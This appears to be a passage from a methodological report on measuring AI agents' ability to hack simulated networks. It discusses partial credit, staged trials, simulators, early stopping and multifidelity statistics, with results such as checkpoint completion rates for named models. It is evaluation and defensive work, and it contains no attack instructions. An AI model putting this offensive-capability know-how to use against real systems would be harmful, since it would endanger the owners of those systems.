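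Scores on small tasks can be a poor guide to results on a range, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If an attack requires nine separate steps to succeed in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time completes the attack in 39 percent of trials, while one that succeeds 80 percent of the time completes it in 13 percent. An agent can often retry a failed step, which narrows the gap. But it also has to explore the network, keep track of stolen passwords and choose its next target, and a task with one container tests little of this. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but fell behind it on The Last Ones.

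### Partial credit

If evaluators count only complete successes, a trial that ends one step short of the goal gets the same score as one that fails at the start. Partial credit, such as AISI's 32-step score for The Last Ones, distinguishes the two.

In preliminary tests of DeepRed, no model gained full control of any of the ten target machines, so scoring without partial credit would have produced almost no information. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore divided the published solution to each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. On average, GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35 percent of the checkpoints, the next best model completed 22 percent and the weakest completed 5 percent.

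Partial credit for completed steps makes each trial more informative, but by much less than the number of steps suggests. Suppose a range has 32 steps in a fixed order, and a trial ends at the first failure. Model A passes each step it reaches 90 percent of the time, and model B 95 percent. Model A then finishes the range in 3 percent of trials and model B in 19 percent. To detect this difference with 80 percent power, evaluators need about 62 trials per model if they count only complete successes, and about 36, or roughly 40 percent fewer, if they count steps.

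Ten trials of model A produce 320 step results, but these are not independent, because an agent that fails at step 5 automatically misses the 27 steps after it. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the share of steps completed, when the true figure is 8.3. The 320 results contain about as much information as 29 independent ones. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by calculating one score per trial and comparing those scores.

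Grading introduces errors too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of human graders averaged 0.78. The best automatic method, in which Gemini 3 Flash summarized the log and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the summary, agreed with people at 0.72. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was below zero with all four judges, probably because the summaries left out or distorted the evidence.

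A list of steps also assumes a particular route. If an agent finds another way in, it may skip several steps and score less than it deserves. This would be a serious problem on Zero Energy, which has no planted route. Evaluators could instead count the machines an agent controls, as Liu and colleagues did in AgentCyberRange, but that rewards an agent for taking over machines it doesn't need.

Partial scores from different tests are hard to compare because researchers define steps differently. Happe and Cito found that six of the papers in their survey analysed sub-tasks, but these papers had no shared definition of a sub-task. Early steps are often easy scanning and later ones are harder, so a model that completes a third of the steps may be much less than a third of the way to being dangerous.

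### Starting midway through an attack

Evaluators can carry out the early steps themselves, take a snapshot, and start every trial from it. The Last Ones partly does this, because the agent begins with a foothold inside the company. Two of the set-ups that Happe and Cito reviewed skip more steps by giving the agent a login on the target machine, so it only needs to gain administrator rights.

Starting trials midway through a range is most useful when a model rarely gets past the early stages. On Cooling Tower, for example, trials that started next to the industrial equipment would have tested the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview on the part of the range it never reached.

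Testing each stage of an attack separately can measure rare successes more efficiently. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model that reaches a stage passes it 30 percent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in 2.7 percent of trials. In 111 full trials, evaluators would expect only three successes, and their estimate of the success rate would typically be off by 57 percent of the true rate. If each stage takes a third as long as the whole attack, the same range time allows 111 trials of each stage. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate that is typically off by 25 percent. Evaluators would need about 570 full trials to get an estimate that accurate.

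Multiplying the pass rates for separate stages gives a valid estimate of success on the whole intrusion only if a model's chance of passing a stage doesn't depend on how it got there. In practice it often does. An agent that has completed the first two stages knows the network and may have collected passwords that help later, but it has also used much of its token budget, and its history may be full of failed ideas. An agent that starts the third stage from the evaluators' snapshot has a fresh budget but only the passwords and notes they give it. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

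Multiplying the success rates of separate stages is reasonable if agents that reach the third stage on their own pass it about as often as agents that start there. Evaluators can check this with full trials, but at a success rate of 30 percent per stage, only 9 percent of those trials reach the third stage, so the check also needs many trials.

### Simulators

A simulator replaces the machines with rules. For a password attack, it looks up whether the attack should work, or picks the result at random with a set probability, instead of running the attack against a real login service. No machine has to boot, so a simulated attack can take a fraction of a second.

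*PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers trained both in a simulator called NASim and on virtual machines. The network had three Linux machines. Each attacker was a small program that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose among six kinds of action. On the virtual machines, identifying an operating system took 3.6 seconds and gaining administrator rights took 13 seconds. In the simulator, every action took less than 30 millionths of a second.

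Training took only 2.5 times as long on the virtual machines as in the simulator, 113 seconds compared with 45. This is partly because PenGym saves the result of each successful action and reuses it instead of running the action again. When the trained attackers ran against the virtual machines, a single attack took about 45 seconds, roughly 20,000 times as long as in the simulator.

When tested on the virtual machines, the simulator-trained attackers reached the goal in all 20 trials, as did those trained on virtual machines, but they needed 12 actions on average instead of 8. Nguyen and colleagues partly blame random failures in the simulator, although they had set the probability of a failed login attack to one in a million. They also mention one badly trained attacker, which is a more likely cause. On three of four other networks, the simulator-trained attacker needed fewer actions at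 the end of training. These results show no clear advantage for training on virtual machines, but the networks were small and simple.

A Swedish project used a simulator because its range was too slow for training. The range runs in CRATE, a facility of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and has 37 virtual machines, most of them running Windows. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained programs to defend this network by switching off or isolating machines. The two million training steps would have taken almost two years on the range, where each step lasts 30 seconds. The simulator trained two defenders in about two hours.

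These training sessions also started the attacker midway, on a random machine. Each session was too short for the attacker to cross the whole network, but the random starts still gave the defenders experience with every part of it.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) then ran the trained defenders on the range itself in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. An automated attack tool, which is not a language model, attacked the network in 134 two-hour sessions. Before each session, the researchers restored a snapshot and gave the machines half an hour to settle. Together, the sessions and settling time took 335 hours, or about two weeks.

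Each session had a penalty score that rose with every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender disabled. The figures below for the range are from sessions with simulated employees at work. Scores are higher in the simulator because its sessions are longer, so only the order within each column matters.

| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, 1% of alerts wrong | Range, attacker on a direct route | Range, exploring attacker |
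|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with wrong alerts | 9,614 | 60,355 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Simple fixed rule | 6,147 | 61,653 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 6,501 | 62,453 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| No action | 81,009 | 81,336 | 2,883 | 10,875 |

When some alerts were wrong, the simulator ranked the three active defenders in the same order as the range did, but unrealistically perfect alerts moved the winner from first to last of the three.

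In the simulator, doing nothing scored far worse than any defence, but on the range it was the best choice against the attacker that took a direct route. That attacker took over few valuable machines in two hours, so disabling machines did more harm than the attack. Against the exploring attacker, the defender trained with wrong alerts did better than doing nothing, but its results varied widely. With only about eight sessions for each combination, the difference could be due to chance.

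The range also had faults. For several rounds the attack tool malfunctioned, and the researchers thought the defenders had stopped it. They noticed the malfunction only when they compared the defenders with having no defense. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check the tool. In an early configuration, the simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off. Throughout the experiment, the attacker's first machine mistakenly lacked monitoring software, so no defender could see or remove the attacker there.

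Nyberg and colleagues also trained an attacker in the simulator. On networks it had not been trained on, its attacks cost less than half as much as those of simple search methods. They didn't test it on the range, so nobody knows whether this advantage would hold there.

Simulators suit these small programs better than they suit language models. The Swedish defenders choose between two actions, and PenGym's attackers have six kinds of action. A language model can type any command or write a new attack program, as GPT-5.5 did in AgentCyberRange. A simulator can't respond correctly to an attack that its designers never considered.

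Simulated networks can still provide training material for language models. Dreadnode's *Worlds* describes a service that generates artificial networks with machines, users and weaknesses, then samples possible attack routes through them. Companies can train a model on saved attacks or let it attack a generated network during training, according to Dreadnode's *Training integration*. The Worlds documentation also suggests using the attacks for evaluation, but gives no figures for how well results carry over to real machines. Until someone publishes such figures, evaluators can use simulated attacks to choose which models to test on a range, but not to replace the range.

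### Stopping early

Stopping early skips trials that would not change the conclusion, without making the others less realistic. Suppose an evaluator plans ten trials and will classify a model as dangerous if at least three succeed. The evaluator can stop at the third success or the eighth failure, because the result is then settled. A model with a 60 percent success rate then needs five trials on average, and a model that never succeeds needs eight.

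Evaluators can also leave out whole models or tasks. Happe and Cito found two papers that used preliminary tests to remove models that were too weak. Al-Kaswan and colleagues prepared 20 harder challenges but postponed them when no model could finish the easy ones. Leaving things out this way is sensible if the easy and hard tasks need the same skills. Otherwise, evaluators can miss a model that does badly on simple web attacks but well on a Windows network.

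Stopping a trial early is riskier. In DeepRed, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of 60 steps, so a lower limit would have saved up to two-thirds of the steps with little loss of progress. But those models were fairly weak, and AISI's results show that newer ones can succeed much later in a trial. McFadyen and colleagues used a safer rule in their main experiments, which did not cover hacking. They ended a trial when a separate model judged three answers in a row to be essentially the same.

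Evaluators who stop early mainly lose an accurate success rate. If they stop at the first success and divide one by the number of trials, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent will score 52 percent on average. The average is too high because a model that succeeds on its first trial scores 100 percent, with no later trials to lower the score.

Comparing two models repeatedly as results arrive causes a similar problem. If the models don't differ, a standard significance test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the evaluator tests ten times and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19 percent. Evaluators can keep it at 5 percent by fixing the stopping rule in advance and using a stricter threshold at each check.

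### Combining cheap and expensive trials

Evaluators can combine container and range results instead of only reporting them side by side. If both versions contain the same tasks, evaluators can use many cheap container trials to improve an estimate based on a few expensive range trials. Statisticians call this a multifidelity method. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) divides such methods into adaptation, fusion and filtering. Combining the results of both versions is fusion, while using container trials to decide which models to test on the range is filtering.

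The combined estimate is:

E = H + α × (A − P)

- E is the estimated average success rate on the expensive version.
- H is the measured average on the expensive version of the tasks that evaluators ran both ways.
- P is the average on the cheap version of those same tasks.
- A is the average on the cheap version of a larger set of tasks.
- α is the amount by which the expensive result usually changes when the cheap result changes by one point.

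Suppose a model succeeds in 40 percent of trials on 30 Windows ranges and 50 percent on container copies of them. Across 130 container networks, including those 30, it succeeds in 56 percent. The 30 ranges were probably harder than average, so 40 percent is too low. If α is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.8 × (56 − 50), or about 45 percent.

Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere (2021), in *MultiFidelity UQ sampling for Stochastic Simulations*, give a formula for the best number of cheap trials per expensive one:

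r = √(Cρ² ÷ (c(1 − ρ²)))

C is the cost of an expensive trial, c is the cost of a cheap one, and ρ is the correlation between their results across tasks. A correlation of 1 means the cheap result predicts the expensive one perfectly, and 0 means it does not help predict it.

A Windows trial can realistically take 20 times as much server time as a container trial. The server in the density example could run 569 container trials a day or 29 Windows trials. The table shows what an evaluator could do with enough server time for 40 Windows trials. It compares the variance (the square of the standard error) with the variance from using all the time for Windows trials.

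| Correlation | Windows trials | Container trials | Fall in variance | Windows trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 91 | 4% | 42 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 144 | 24% | 53 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 253 | 59% | 99 |

Below a correlation of about 0.43, the container trials use more server time than they are worth.

Container and Windows results are correlated only because some networks are harder than others in both versions. Separate runs of an agent are independent, so the result of the third container trial doesn't help predict the result of the third Windows trial, even on copies of the same network. An evaluator with a single range therefore can't use this method, however many container trials are available. The method requires many matched pairs of tasks, and AISI's narrow tasks don't provide these pairs because they are not small copies of its ranges.

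Random variation between runs also hides much of the correlation. Suppose success rates average 50 percent, vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, and have a true correlation of 0.9 between the two versions. If evaluators run each version of each task once, the measured correlation is only 0.23. Three runs of each raise it to 0.45, and ten raise it to 0.69. But ten runs per range take time that could go to new ranges. The method is therefore most useful when ranges are so expensive to build that evaluators would run many trials on each one anyway.

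Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has shown how well this can work in cyber experiments without AI agents. In *Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)*, Pinar, Tarman and colleagues (2021) studied how many alerts an intrusion detection system raises when malware communicates with its operators. Running real software on virtual machines took 162 seconds, while a mathematical model took a thousandth of a second.

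The researchers tested 40 settings on the virtual machines, with ten runs each, which took 18 hours. They also ran the mathematical model about 4.6 million times, which took only 77 minutes. Adding these runs reduced the variance by 70 to 97 percent, depending on the moment in the attack. Using those 77 minutes for more virtual-machine runs would have covered only three more settings and reduced the variance by about 7 percent.

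Repeating the runs of the mathematical model mattered here too. When the researchers averaged only ten of these runs per setting instead of 274, with the same total computation, the smallest improvement was 58 percent instead of 70. In *Exploration of multifidelity UQ sampling strategies for computer network applications*, Geraci, Crussell and colleagues also found that the combined method beat ordinary sampling on every network problem they tried.

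AI trials are a less favourable case than Sandia's, where expensive runs took 162,000 times as long as cheap ones. A full trial with Claude Opus costs about $87 with containers and $100 with Windows VMs on a shared server, and $85 of each is for tokens. If money is the limit, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99 before container trials were worth adding. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, tokens cost only $1.19, and a Windows trial costs about 13 times as much as a container trial when each Windows machine runs separately in the cloud. Adding container trials could then save money as well as server time.

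Evaluators could reduce the token cost by shortening the cheap tasks. But a short task leaves out much of what makes a range difficult, so its results would probably correlate less well with results from the range.

### Bias and chance

More container trials can't correct for what the containers leave out. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 percent of trials on a container network but only 40 percent on the Windows network it represents, because the model handles Active Directory badly. A thousand container trials would measure the 60 percent to within a point or two, but that result would still be 20 points above the Windows rate. More trials also can't make up for the absence of kernel attacks, which evaluators can't safely allow when containers share the server's kernel.

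The rate measured in a few realistic trials can be further from the true rate than the container result is. With six trials on the Windows network, chance typically puts the measured rate about 20 points off 40 percent, as much as the bias in the container result. With three trials, the typical error is 28 points. An evaluator who can run only three realistic trials would on average get closer to the true rate by using containers, if the bias is no larger than in this example.

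This bias affects comparisons between models less. If leaving out Windows machines raises every model's score by 20 points, the difference between two models stays the same. The difference changes if one model is much better with Windows than the other, and only tests on Windows can reveal that.

Three trials per model are also too few to show which of two models is better. Even if one model succeeds every time and the other never does, Fisher's exact test gives a p of 0.10, which is not significant. If there is time for only six range trials, it may be better to give all six to the model that did best on the container tasks. If that model's true success rate on the range is 30 percent, the chance of at least one success is 88 percent with six trials and 66 percent with three.
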